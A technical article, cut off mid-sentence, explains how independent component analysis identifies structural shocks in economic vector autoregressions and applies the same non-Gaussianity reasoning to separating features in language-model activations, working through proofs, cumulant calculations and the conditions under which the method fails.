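# Separating features in language-model activations by non-Gaussianity: the economists' method of independent shocks and where its assumptions fail

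## Economic shocks, model features and the mixing equation they share

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering hidden variables from data that mix them together. It assumes that each measurement is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, that these variables are statistically independent, and that at most one of them has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Economists use it to separate the shocks that move an economy. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, have applied it to the numbers a language model computes as it processes text.

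Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the problem with a room where two people speak at once and two microphones stand in different places. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices. Put the recordings at one instant into a vector x and the voices into a vector s, and the arrangement becomes

$$x = As.$$

Each column of the mixing matrix A lists how strongly one voice reaches each microphone. Someone who has only the recordings x must work out both A and the voices s. No method can recover the order or scale of the voices, because doubling a voice while halving its column leaves the recordings unchanged, and so does swapping the two voices along with their columns. Identification therefore means that the distribution of x determines A up to the order, sign and scale of its columns.

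### Shocks in an economy

Macroeconomists meet the same equation in quarterly statistics. The course text *Identification based on non-normality of the shocks* works through United States data from 1959 to 2015 on inflation, the output gap (how far production stands from its sustainable level) and the short-term interest rate. Disturbances that no statistical office records move all three at once: a change in supply, a change in demand, an unexpected decision by the central bank. The usual model is the structural vector autoregression, or SVAR:

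$$y_t = c + \Phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \Phi_p y_{t-p} + u_t, \qquad u_t = A s_t.$$

Here y_t is the vector of variables in quarter t, c is a vector of constants, and the matrices Φ give the effect of the previous p quarters (six in the course text's example). The residual u_t is the part of y_t that past values do not predict. The model treats u_t as a linear mixture As_t of structural shocks s_t. Economists call A the impact matrix because each column gives one shock's effect on every variable within the quarter. Ordinary regression on past values gives the Φ matrices and the residuals. An economist who also knew A could compute the shocks as A⁻¹u_t and trace their effects through later quarters.

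Getting A is the hard part. The traditional assumption says only that the shocks are uncorrelated, with each other and over time. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Qian, in *SVAR Identification From Higher Moments*, show by counting why this falls short. Take two variables and scale each shock so that the diagonal of A is 1. Then u₁ = s₁ + a₁₂s₂ and u₂ = a₂₁s₁ + s₂, and the covariance matrix of the residuals supplies three equations:

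$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Var}(u_1) &= \sigma_1^2 + a_{12}^2\sigma_2^2,\\
\mathrm{Var}(u_2) &= a_{21}^2\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2,\\
\mathrm{Cov}(u_1,u_2) &= a_{21}\sigma_1^2 + a_{12}\sigma_2^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The left-hand sides are three known numbers, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns: a₁₂, a₂₁ and the two shock variances. More quarters of data make the three numbers more precise but do not add a fourth. With n variables, the covariance matrix gives n(n+1)/2 numbers for n² unknowns, a shortfall of n(n−1)/2. The shortfall is 1 for two variables and 294,528 for a vector of 768 coordinates, the width of a small language model.

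The missing number matters a good deal. The course text takes one impact matrix, gives its shocks unit variance, and rotates the matrix by 60 degrees to get another:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AQ \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.23 & 0.13 \\ 0.37 & 1.37 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices produce variances of 5 and 2 and a covariance of 1. Suppose the first variable is inflation and the second is real activity. Under the first matrix, one shock moves them in opposite directions, as a supply shock usually does. Under the second, each shock moves both variables in the same direction, so neither looks like a supply shock. If the shocks are Gaussian, the two matrices imply the same distribution for the data, so even an infinite sample could not distinguish them.

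Economists have traditionally used economic knowledge to identify A. They may assume that some variables do not react to some shocks within the quarter, which puts zeros in A, or they may fix the signs of certain effects, or find an outside variable that correlates with only one shock. ICA uses a statistical assumption instead. In *Identification and estimation of non-Gaussian structural vector autoregressions*, Lanne, Meitz and Saikkonen (2015) prove that A is identified if the shocks are independent and at most one is Gaussian. They describe this identification as statistical, not economic. The method does not label the shocks, so the economist still needs outside information to decide which one is monetary policy.

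### Features in a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector, called an activation, for each token position. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) collected a million activations per layer from three models, at randomly chosen positions in a text corpus. The model had read the text before each position, so the activation reflects that context as well as the token.

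The linear representation hypothesis proposes a structure for these vectors. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where x is now a piece of text, h(x) is its activation, ρ_j(x) measures some interpretable property, such as whether the text is in French, and w_j is a fixed vector. That vector is the feature direction, and the value of the property is the feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the same model as h = Wf, with the feature directions as the columns of W. Apart from the letters, this is x = As.

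The classic evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is arithmetic on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many later cases, including a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening it steered the model's text towards the bridge. The survey also separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature has a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some do.

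In one of their cases, the accuracy of linear classifiers depended heavily on the choice of feature. Researchers trained the classifiers on the activations of a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Classifiers for black against white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while classifiers for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent at one of the middle layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

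ICA needs something close to the strong version, because x = As has to account for all or nearly all of the activation. A few well-supported directions would not be enough if they left a large nonlinear remainder.

Superposition means that a model represents more features than the activation has dimensions. Some feature directions must then overlap, so reading along one also picks up part of another.

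A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. It is the standard tool for finding features that nobody has named in advance.

### Zero correlation and independence

Two variables have zero correlation when the average of their product equals the product of their averages. They are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions, so that learning the value of one changes no probability concerning the other. Independence implies

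$$E[g(s_1)\,h(s_2)] = E[g(s_1)]\;E[h(s_2)]$$

for every pair of functions g and h for which the averages exist. Zero correlation is the single case in which g and h leave the variables as they are.

Two features can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, two features might both be zero at the same nine out of every ten token positions, while at the tenth, separate coin tosses set each to +1 or −1. Their signs agree as often as they disagree, so their average product and correlation are zero. But whenever one feature is nonzero, the other is too. Montiel Olea and colleagues describe the economic counterpart, in which two shocks share one volatility that rises and falls over time. They consider such a process consistent with episodes like the Covid-19 recession.

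Two quantities beyond the covariance help to describe this. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

$$\frac{E[(s-\mu)^4]}{\left(E[(s-\mu)^2]\right)^2} - 3,$$

with μ the mean of s. It equals zero for a Gaussian variable and is large for a variable that is mostly quiet and occasionally extreme. Each feature in the example has a variance of 0.1 and a fourth moment of 0.1, which makes its excess kurtosis 0.1/0.01 − 3 = 7.

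Cumulants are combinations of moments whose cross terms vanish when the variables are independent. The covariance is the second-order cross cumulant. For two variables with mean zero, one of the fourth-order cross cumulants is

$$E[s_1^2 s_2^2] - E[s_1^2]\,E[s_2^2] - 2\left(E[s_1 s_2]\right)^2.$$

In the example, the fourth-order cumulant is 0.1 − 0.01 − 0 = 0.09. If the two features' quiet periods were unrelated, the first term would drop to 0.01 and the cumulant to zero. The covariance is zero in both cases, so only the cumulant distinguishes them.

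### The table of correspondences

| In x = As | Structural vector autoregression | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | A quarter | A token position |
| Entry of x | One variable's residual | One activation coordinate |
| Source | Structural shock | Feature |
| Mixing matrix A | Impact matrix | Matrix of feature directions |
| Column of A | Effect of one shock on every variable within the quarter | One feature direction |
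| Outside information for naming sources | Signs and shapes of the economic responses | Text on which a component is strongly active |

The comparison between the two literatures is an analogy. No one has proved that a language model generates its activations the way the SVAR generates quarterly data, and a result proved in one literature applies in the other only where its assumptions also hold.

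Several people have made parts of the comparison. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, point out that "sources" in ICA and "features" in interpretability are two names for the same hidden variables, and they trace the use of ICA on word statistics to work from 2003. Liu and Han applied ICA to the activations of current language models. In time-series analysis, Hyvärinen, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of a Structural Vector Autoregression Model Using Non-Gaussianity*, combined non-Gaussian models with autoregression and applied them to financial and brain-imaging data.

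Kun Zhang, one of the authors of that 2010 paper, is also an author of the work that comes nearest to the whole analogy. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, come to the problem from causal representation learning, which looks for hidden causal variables in data, and not from economics. In their model the features z_t at token t follow an autoregression of their own, and a linear map G turns them into the activation:

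$$x_t = G z_t, \qquad z_t = \sum_{\tau} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The matrices B_τ carry influence from earlier tokens, M carries influence between features at the same token, and the entries of the noise ε_t are independent. If G is square and invertible, solving for x_t gives

$$x_t = \sum_{\tau} G(I-M)^{-1}B_\tau G^{-1}x_{t-\tau} + G(I-M)^{-1}\varepsilon_t,$$

which is an SVAR with impact matrix A = G(I−M)⁻¹.

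The algebra shows that the table is imprecise. A shock corresponds to ε, the new part of a feature at this token, rather than to the whole feature. A column of the impact matrix equals a feature's direction only when that feature has no effect on other features at the same token. Song and colleagues report one such effect, with a coefficient of 0.23, between two features for legal citations. If that were the only such effect, a unit shock to the first feature would move the activation by the first feature's direction plus 0.23 times the second's, and ICA on the residuals would return that sum.

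### Where the correspondence can fail

Independence is the assumption most open to doubt. Economists assume that shocks are uncorrelated, but Montiel Olea and colleagues still rejected independence in some specifications of a standard model of United States monetary policy. For properties of text, even the assumption of no correlation fails. In the encyclopedia text that Prieto and colleagues studied, "December" tends to appear with "Christmas", and the names of the months have a cyclic pattern of correlations. Standard ICA forces its components to be uncorrelated, so it cannot return two correlated features intact.

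The number of sources also differs. An SVAR of this kind has as many shocks as variables, so A is square and the economist can invert it. Under superposition, A has more columns than rows, but Shi and colleagues note that conventional ICA returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

Linearity is a modelling choice in both fields, but there are specific counterexamples in language models. Lee and colleagues list days of the week and months of the year, which some models arrange in a circle. A circle takes up two dimensions, so a single direction and a number can't describe a position on it.

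Before unmixing, the SVAR removes everything that past quarters predict. Liu and Han instead rescaled each activation to unit length and subtracted the mean, which leaves in whatever the earlier text made predictable. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) came closer to the economist's residual by splitting each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new. ICA's sources can represent properties of the text so far if it receives the whole activation, but only what the latest token added if it receives just the new part.

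## What non-Gaussianity identifies, and why

Suppose that A is square and invertible and that the independent sources have mean zero and unit variance. Assuming unit variance loses no generality, because the scale of a source is arbitrary. Under these assumptions, the covariance matrix of x determines A up to a rotation, whether x is a whole activation or only the part that the context does not predict. A theorem about sums of independent variables then determines the rotation.

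### Whitening leaves a rotation

Independent sources with unit variance have the identity matrix I as their covariance matrix, so the covariance matrix of x is Σ = AAᵀ. Whitening multiplies x by a matrix V, computed from Σ, for which VΣVᵀ = I. The whitened data are

$$z = Vx = VAs = Rs, \qquad RR^\top = VAA^\top V^\top = V\Sigma V^\top = I.$$

A matrix R with RRᵀ = I is orthogonal. It preserves lengths and angles, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Finding R also gives A, because A = V⁻¹R.

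The two impact matrices from the inflation example, A and AQ, share one covariance matrix and therefore one V. With the lower-triangular V that economists commonly use,

$$VA \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.89 \\ -0.89 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad VAQ \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.00 & 0.06 \\ -0.06 & 1.00 \end{pmatrix}.$$

These are clockwise rotations by 63.4 and 3.4 degrees, so the disagreement about whether the economy has a supply shock is only about one angle. In n dimensions a rotation has n(n−1)/2 free angles, which equals the shortfall in the earlier count of equations.

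If the sources are Gaussian, nothing in the data can supply the angle. Independent Gaussian variables with unit variance have the joint density

$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-n/2}\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z_1^2+\dots+z_n^2)\right),$$

which depends on z only through its length, and rotations do not change lengths. Hyvärinen and Oja contrast this with two uniformly distributed sources, whose joint values fill a square. Mixing turns the square into a parallelogram with edges along the columns of A. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but a tilted one, and the tilt is R. A Gaussian cloud is round, so it has no tilt to measure.

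### The Darmois-Skitovich theorem

The square suggests that other shapes might also reveal their tilt. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich separately proved the general fact in 1953. Take independent variables s₁, …, s_N and form two weighted sums,

$$v_1 = a_1s_1+\dots+a_Ns_N, \qquad v_2 = b_1s_1+\dots+b_Ns_N.$$

If v₁ and v₂ are independent, then every s_i with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian (counting a constant as a Gaussian with zero variance). Two sums that share a non-Gaussian s_i are therefore dependent, even when they are uncorrelated.

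*On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) goes through the proof using characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable s is E[exp(iωs)] as a function of ω, and it determines the distribution of s. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

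With two sources of unit variance, the argument takes a few lines. Rotate them by an angle t:

$$y_1 = s_1\cos t + s_2 \sin t, \qquad y_2 = -s_1\sin t + s_2\cos t.$$

Write ψ₁ and ψ₂ for the logarithms of the sources' characteristic functions. Since the sources are independent,

$$\log E\!\left[e^{i(\alpha y_1+\beta y_2)}\right] = \psi_1(\alpha\cos t-\beta\sin t)+\psi_2(\alpha\sin t+\beta\cos t).$$

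If y₁ and y₂ are independent too, the left-hand side is a function of α alone plus a function of β alone. Differentiating once by α and once by β makes such a sum vanish, which leaves

$$\sin t\cos t\,\left[\psi_2''(\alpha\sin t+\beta\cos t)-\psi_1''(\alpha\cos t-\beta\sin t)\right]=0.$$

The factor in front is zero when t is a multiple of 90 degrees, where the rotation only swaps the sources or flips their signs. At any other angle, the bracket must be zero for all small α and β. The arguments of ψ₁″ and ψ₂″ can take any pair of small values, so both functions must equal the same constant. Unit variance makes that constant −1. So ψ₁(ω) = ψ₂(ω) = −ω²/2, the logarithm of a standard Gaussian's characteristic function. The calculation holds only near ω = 0, but that is enough to determine all the moments, and only a Gaussian has these moments.

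For more than two sources, Pavan and Miranda use a lemma to show that the logarithms must be polynomials. A theorem of Marcinkiewicz then leaves only the polynomials of Gaussians and constants. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a direct proof using second derivatives, as above, without using the Darmois-Skitovich theorem.

### Comon's condition

In the 1980s, engineers separated signals by making the outputs independent, but they had no proof that this had to work. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) proved it using the Darmois-Skitovich theorem.

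If two solutions fit the same whitened data, z = Rs = R′s′, and both s and s′ have independent entries, then s′ = Qs, where Q = R′ᵀR is orthogonal. Any two entries of s′ are independent weighted sums of the original sources, so any source with a non-zero weight in both must be Gaussian. If no source is Gaussian, each column of Q has only one non-zero entry, so Q can only reorder the sources and flip their signs.

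A single Gaussian source does not spoil this. Funovits (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of SVARMA models with Independent and Non-Gaussian Inputs*, settles the case with a covariance. Suppose the Gaussian source s_g is the only one that s′ᵢ and s′ⱼ share. Their covariance is then q_{ig}q_{jg}, which is not zero, yet independent variables have zero covariance. The Gaussian source therefore can't appear in both either. Two Gaussian sources can, because their products may cancel:

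$$q_{ig}q_{jg}+q_{ih}q_{jh}=0.$$

That cancellation is the undetectable rotation of the Gaussian cloud, and it is why Comon's condition allows one Gaussian source but not two.

The argument uses only two entries of s′ at a time, so, as Pavan and Miranda point out, it is enough to make the outputs independent in pairs. With hundreds of components, there are far fewer pairs than possible groups. The shortcut relies on the true sources being mutually independent, which pairwise independence of the outputs doesn't prove.

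### One cumulant term per column

Characteristic functions suit proofs better than computation. Cumulants lead to the same conclusion through quantities that an analyst can estimate from data. Collect all the fourth-order cumulants of z, including the cross cumulants, in an array with four indices. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, write this array, called the cumulant tensor, as a sum with one term per source:

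$$\kappa_4(z)_{abcd} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} k_j\, r_{aj}\,r_{bj}\,r_{cj}\,r_{dj}.$$

Here k_j is the fourth cumulant of source j, and r_{aj} is entry a of column j of R. Because each source has variance one, k_j equals its excess kurtosis. The cross cumulants of independent sources are zero, so no products of different columns appear.

The covariance matrix has a similar formula, with two factors of r instead of four and with every weight equal to one:

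$$\mathrm{Cov}(z)_{ab} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} r_{aj}r_{bj} = I_{ab}.$$

This sum is the identity matrix for every rotation R, so it carries no information about R. The fourth-order sum changes with R, and its decomposition into orthogonal columns is unique, up to order and sign, as long as at most one of the weights k_j is zero. This holds even when all the weights are equal, whereas a matrix with equal eigenvalues does not determine its eigenvectors. *A Spectral Framework for Non-Gaussian SVARs* (Guay and Stevanovic, 2026) recovers economic shocks from whitened residuals by this kind of decomposition.

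Comon's condition differs slightly from the cumulant condition because a non-Gaussian source can have a fourth cumulant of zero, which removes it from the fourth-order sum. The third-order tensor, or one above fourth order, may still reveal it. By Marcinkiewicz's theorem, only a Gaussian or a constant has cumulants that are all zero beyond some order.

### Two sources, one angle

For two sources the whole problem fits on a circle. Fourth cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its fourth cumulant by c⁴. The projection y₁ = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t always has unit variance, and its excess kurtosis is

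$$k(t)=k_1\cos^4 t+k_2\sin^4 t.$$

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak, heavy tails and an excess kurtosis of 3. If two independent Laplace sources have equal variance, a projection of them has an excess kurtosis of 3 along either source's axis and 3(¼ + ¼) = 1.5 at 45 degrees. The projection's variance is the same at every angle because the squares of the cosine and sine add to one. Its kurtosis is lower between the axes because it depends on their fourth powers, which add to less than one there. An analyst can therefore find a source by rotating the projection until its kurtosis is largest.

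| Angle from the true axes | Excess kurtosis of y₁ | Excess kurtosis of y₂ | Cross cumulant of y₁ and y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 15° | 2.625 | 2.625 | 0.375 |
| 30° | 1.875 | 1.875 | 1.125 |
| 45° | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last column gives the fourth-order cross cumulant, introduced in the shared-quiet-periods example, for the two rotated projections. In every row, the two kurtoses plus twice the cross cumulant equal 6. The total is constant because a rotation doesn't change the length of (y₁, y₂), so it doesn't change the average fourth power of that length either. When a rotation lowers the sum of the kurtoses, the cross cumulant therefore rises by half as much, and the projections become dependent.

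Hyvärinen and Oja derive a version of this trade-off that does not rely on fourth moments. They measure non-Gaussianity by negentropy, which is how far a variable's entropy falls below that of a Gaussian with the same variance, and dependence by mutual information, which is zero only for independent variables. For uncorrelated components of unit variance, mutual information equals a constant minus the sum of the negentropies, so minimizing the dependence between components is the same as maximizing their total non-Gaussianity.

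The kurtosis formula also applies when the two sources have different distributions. If s₂ is Gaussian, then k(t) = k₁cos⁴t, which peaks at s₁, and s₂ must lie at right angles to it. If s₁ is Laplace and s₂ is uniform, with an excess kurtosis of −1.2, k(t) falls from 3 at s₁ to −1.2 at s₂ and crosses zero near 51.5 degrees. The projection at that angle has zero excess kurtosis but is not Gaussian. Searching for peaks in the absolute value of k(t) still finds both axes.

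The table also shows why the angle is hard to estimate precisely from few observations. The curve is nearly flat at its peak, so an error of 15 degrees lowers the kurtosis by only an eighth, and sampling noise can easily hide a difference that small.

### Sparse features are strongly non-Gaussian

Interpretability researchers usually expect features to be sparse, meaning inactive at most token positions. The simplest sparse feature equals one at a share p of positions and zero elsewhere. Ribot and colleagues give a recursion for the cumulants of such an on-off variable: κ₁ = p, and each later cumulant is p(1−p) times the derivative of the one before with respect to p. Three steps lead to

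$$\kappa_2=p(1-p),\qquad \kappa_3=p(1-p)(1-2p),\qquad \kappa_4=p(1-p)\,[1-6p(1-p)],$$

so the excess kurtosis is

$$\frac{\kappa_4}{\kappa_2^2}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-6.$$

At p = 0.01 this is 101 − 6 = 95, more than thirty times the Laplace value. Skewness, the third cumulant after scaling to unit variance, also grows as the feature gets rarer.

| Share of tokens where the feature is on | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
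|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −2 |
| 21.1% | 1.41 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.67 | 5.1 |
| 1% | 9.85 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 995 |

A feature's strength when it is on does not affect its kurtosis, as long as that strength is constant. If the strength varies, the tails get even heavier. A feature active on 1% of tokens, with an exponentially distributed strength, has an excess kurtosis of about 597. The 21.1% row shows a limitation of kurtosis-based methods. A feature that is simply on for 21.1% of tokens and off for the rest is far from Gaussian, but kurtosis alone does not distinguish it from a Gaussian, while skewness does.

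Now mix many of these features. A projection with weights w₁, …, w_n whose squares add to one has an excess kurtosis of

$$k_1w_1^4+\dots+k_nw_n^4.$$

If 100 independent features, each active on 1% of tokens, contribute equally, every squared weight is 1/100, and the excess kurtosis of the mixture is a single feature's 95 divided by 100, or 0.95. With 768 features it is 0.12. A random direction in the whitened space weights the features unequally and has, on average, 3/(n+2) of a single feature's excess kurtosis, or about 0.37 for n = 768. A researcher who plotted individual activation coordinates might see nearly perfect bell curves and conclude that ICA could not separate the features, even though every feature was extremely non-Gaussian.

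A sparse feature stands out against this background even in directions far from its own. A direction 60 degrees away still has an excess kurtosis of roughly 95/16, or about 6, while a Laplace source at the same angle would contribute less than 0.2.

The central limit theorem explains the drift towards the bell curve. Pavan and Miranda pair it with Cramér's theorem, by which a finite sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian only if every variable in it is Gaussian. Mixing non-Gaussian sources therefore weakens the signal used for identification but doesn't remove it. The 0.12 above is small but not zero, and would be enough with unlimited data. With real data, a source that combines hundreds of weak influences may be impossible to tell from a Gaussian one.

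### Order, sign and scale

Lanne and colleagues needed a single matrix for their statistical theory, so they used a rule to fix the order, sign and scale of its columns. They scale each column of A to length one, reorder the columns so that each diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than the entries to its right, and then rescale the columns so that the diagonal entries equal one. The rule fails only for exceptional matrices, such as those with exact ties.

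Economists can accept the remaining ambiguity because they know what their variables mean. *Identification based on non-normality of the shocks* names its three estimated shocks by the signs of their effects. An unexpected tightening by the central bank, for example, lowers both inflation and activity. Identification also lets economists test older assumptions, such as the usual zeros in A, which Lanne and colleagues rejected in a study of US monetary policy and financial markets.

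Activation coordinates have no such meanings, so a rule based on the diagonal of A would be arbitrary in a language model. The sign is easier to choose because a feature that is usually off has strongly positive skewness. An analyst can orient each component to make its skewness positive, and large values then mean "on". Scale is more likely to mislead. With unit variance, an on-off feature active on 1% of tokens is −0.1 when off and about 9.9 when on, while one active on half the tokens is −1 when off and 1 when on. The larger value reflects the feature's rarity and doesn't measure how strongly the model uses it.

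### When several sources are Gaussian

A 768-dimensional activation could easily contain more than one nearly Gaussian source. Comon's condition then fails, so A as a whole is not identified, but much of it still is. *Identification of independent structural shocks in the presence of multiple Gaussian components* (Maxand, 2020) shows that the non-Gaussian shocks remain unique however many of the others are Gaussian. An economist who cares only about monetary policy therefore needs only the monetary policy shock to be non-Gaussian, and can leave the rest of the system unidentified.

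The reason is already in the proof. A column of Q with two non-zero entries belongs to a Gaussian source, so every non-Gaussian source keeps a column with a single entry of 1 or −1. Since Q is orthogonal, nothing else can enter that row. After reordering, Q splits into two blocks:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix} P & 0\\ 0 & O\end{pmatrix}.$$

P only reorders the non-Gaussian sources and flips their signs, while O is an arbitrary rotation of the Gaussian ones. The data therefore determine each non-Gaussian direction, but only the subspace that the Gaussian directions span. The Gaussian terms have zero weight in the cumulant tensor, so they drop out and leave the other columns unchanged.

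If 68 of 768 sources were Gaussian, 68 × 67/2 = 2,278 of the 294,528 angles would be undetermined, and the other 700 directions would be as well determined as before. ICA software would still return 68 directions for the Gaussian subspace. These would look like the other 700, but their orientation would depend on sampling noise and where the search started.

### Conditions to check

Using these results to read feature directions out of a language model requires several things to be true of its activations:

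1. The mixing is linear, and one matrix A applies at every token position in the sample.
2. There are no more sources than dimensions. Gaussian noise confined to directions that the features do not use is harmless, since it only adds Gaussian sources. Noise spread over all directions adds to the covariance matrix, and whitening then generally no longer turns the feature directions into perpendicular ones.
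3. The sources have finite variance, and a method based on fourth cumulants also needs finite fourth moments.
4. The sources are mutually independent. Ribot and colleagues prove that somewhat weaker conditions can be enough, but zero correlation is not. In the earlier example of two features with shared quiet periods, the excess kurtosis is 7 along each feature and 17 halfway between them, because their sum is non-zero at only one position in twenty. A search for the largest kurtosis would return the sum and the difference of the two features.
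5. At most one source is Gaussian, or the analyst interprets only the components that are clearly non-Gaussian. Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana (2021), in *Moment tests of independent components*, provide tests for the normality of a single shock and for dependence among several.
6. The chosen statistic can detect the non-Gaussianity that is there. Kurtosis misses an on-off feature active on 21.1% of tokens, and skewness misses any symmetric source.

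## Choosing what to decompose: whole activations or what the context does not predict

Whether the sources in x = As are independent depends partly on which vector the analyst uses as x. Economists use the residual u_t because they expect inflation, output and interest rates to influence one another for years, and they claim independence only for the shocks that remain after regression on the past. In the model of Hyvärinen and colleagues, the disturbances are independent of each other and over time, but the observed series need not be. Rearranging their equations shows that the ICA model holds for the residuals of the autoregression.

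The claim rests on economists' idea of shocks as unrelated impulses that spread through the economy and cause everything else. Two impulses with a common cause would not be the basic ones. Montiel Olea and colleagues find this argument reasonable but point out that the impulses must also enter the equations additively. The impulses do not enter additively under the shared volatility described earlier. Even this partial justification doesn't extend to the observed series, or to an activation that reflects everything earlier in the text.

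### What happens when ICA skips the regression

Take two variables that both depend on the first variable's previous value:

$$y_{1,t} = 0.8\,y_{1,t-1} + s_{1,t}, \qquad y_{2,t} = 0.8\,y_{1,t-1} + s_{2,t}.$$

The shocks are independent Laplace variables with unit variance. Each shock moves only one variable within the quarter, so the columns of the true impact matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Suppose an economist runs ICA on y₁ and y₂ directly. Write m_t for y_{1,t−1}, which depends only on earlier shocks and is therefore independent of both current ones. Then

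$$\begin{pmatrix} y_{1,t}\\ y_{2,t}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}s_{1,t} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}s_{2,t} + \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.8\end{pmatrix}m_t.$$

The past is now a third source, but there are only two measurements. A linear combination of y₁ and y₂ can cancel at most one of the three sources, so any two different combinations share at least one. All three sources are non-Gaussian, so by the Darmois-Skitovich theorem the two combinations are dependent. No unmixing matrix can therefore make the outputs independent, but ICA software will still return a matrix.

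In this example ICA returns the difference and the sum of the two variables. The difference is s₁ − s₂, and its excess kurtosis is 1.5, compared with about 0.47 for the sum. In whitened coordinates, the excess kurtosis at an angle θ from the difference is roughly 1.5 − 1.03 sin²θ, so a search for the largest kurtosis stops at the difference. The estimated columns point along (1, −1) and (1, 1). The economist would report two shocks that don't exist, one that pushes the variables apart and another that moves them together. If the economist first regresses both variables on y_{1,t−1}, this removes m, and ICA on the residuals finds the correct columns.

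Sampling quarters at random, far apart, would not help, because every row of the dataset would still contain m even though the rows would be nearly independent of each other. The same is true of activations sampled at random token positions, as Liu and Han's were.

Persistence alone does not prevent ICA from working. If the second equation had 0.8y_{2,t−1} in place of 0.8y_{1,t−1}, the two variables would be independent series, and ICA on the series themselves would work. As Montiel Olea and colleagues note, identification does not require shocks to be independent over time. The problem in the example is that one source's past affects another source's present.

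### The corresponding residual in a language model

Current language models are mostly transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets the activation at one token draw on all earlier tokens. The closest counterpart of the economist's residual would subtract the activation that the earlier tokens lead one to expect:

$$r_t = x_t - E[x_t \mid \text{tokens before } t].$$

If x_t = Gz_t, with the features in z_t and their directions in G, then

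$$r_t = G\left(z_t - E[z_t \mid \text{tokens before } t]\right).$$

The mixing stays linear no matter how complicated the prediction is, because averaging is a linear operation. A researcher could approximate the expected activation by running the model on many possible next tokens and averaging the resulting activations, weighted by the model's own probabilities.

The unpredicted parts of two features can still be dependent. For example, two on-off features might each be active on 0.1 percent of tokens in ordinary text and 10 percent in legal text. The unpredicted part of each then has a variance of about 0.001 in ordinary text and 0.09 in legal text. Because the two variances rise and fall together, this is the economists' shared-volatility problem again. Dependence can also arise because a single token can switch on several features at once.

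Song and colleagues remove the influence of earlier tokens from the features rather than from the activations. They train a linear encoder and decoder together with the lag matrices B_τ and the same-token matrix M. They penalize the absolute size of the leftover noise, which amounts to assuming that the noise follows a Laplace distribution rather than the Gaussian used in earlier work. On Pythia-160M, a small research model with 768-dimensional activations, they used 50 million tokens and up to 20 lags.

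Some lagged effects cross from one feature to another, as in the two-variable example. A feature for formal vocabulary such as "senate" raises later activations of a feature for verbs such as "deny", with a coefficient of 0.99, and nationality adjectives raise the nouns that tend to follow them, with 0.81. In legal documents, where "appeals" often precedes "affirmed", the strongest relation was about 20 standard deviations, against 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. For emails the figures were 2.66 and 0.74. These results suggest that whole activations do not meet the safe condition, at least in formulaic text. However, a regression on twenty lags can't remove the effect of a topic that an author set up a thousand tokens earlier.

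### Growing dimension and changing correlations

A standard SAE makes no attempt to remove the past. Lubana and colleagues show what its training objective assumes about token positions. The objective adds up, over positions, a reconstruction error and a penalty R on the sparse code z_t. In Bayesian terms the penalty is minus the logarithm of a prior probability, and a sum of penalties becomes a product of priors:

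$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

Under this prior, the features at one position therefore carry no information about those at the next, and the number of active features has the same distribution at position 5 as at position 500.

An estimate can still be reliable when a working assumption behind it is false. Montiel Olea and colleagues give the example of ordinary regression, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood with independent Gaussian shocks of constant variance but remains consistent when none of those conditions hold. False assumptions may do more harm in SAEs. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations near some point vary in at least as many dimensions as the number of features the SAE may use for each activation, and the reconstruction error is low, then some neighbouring activations must receive different sets of features. The features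 would then change abruptly along a smooth path through activation space.

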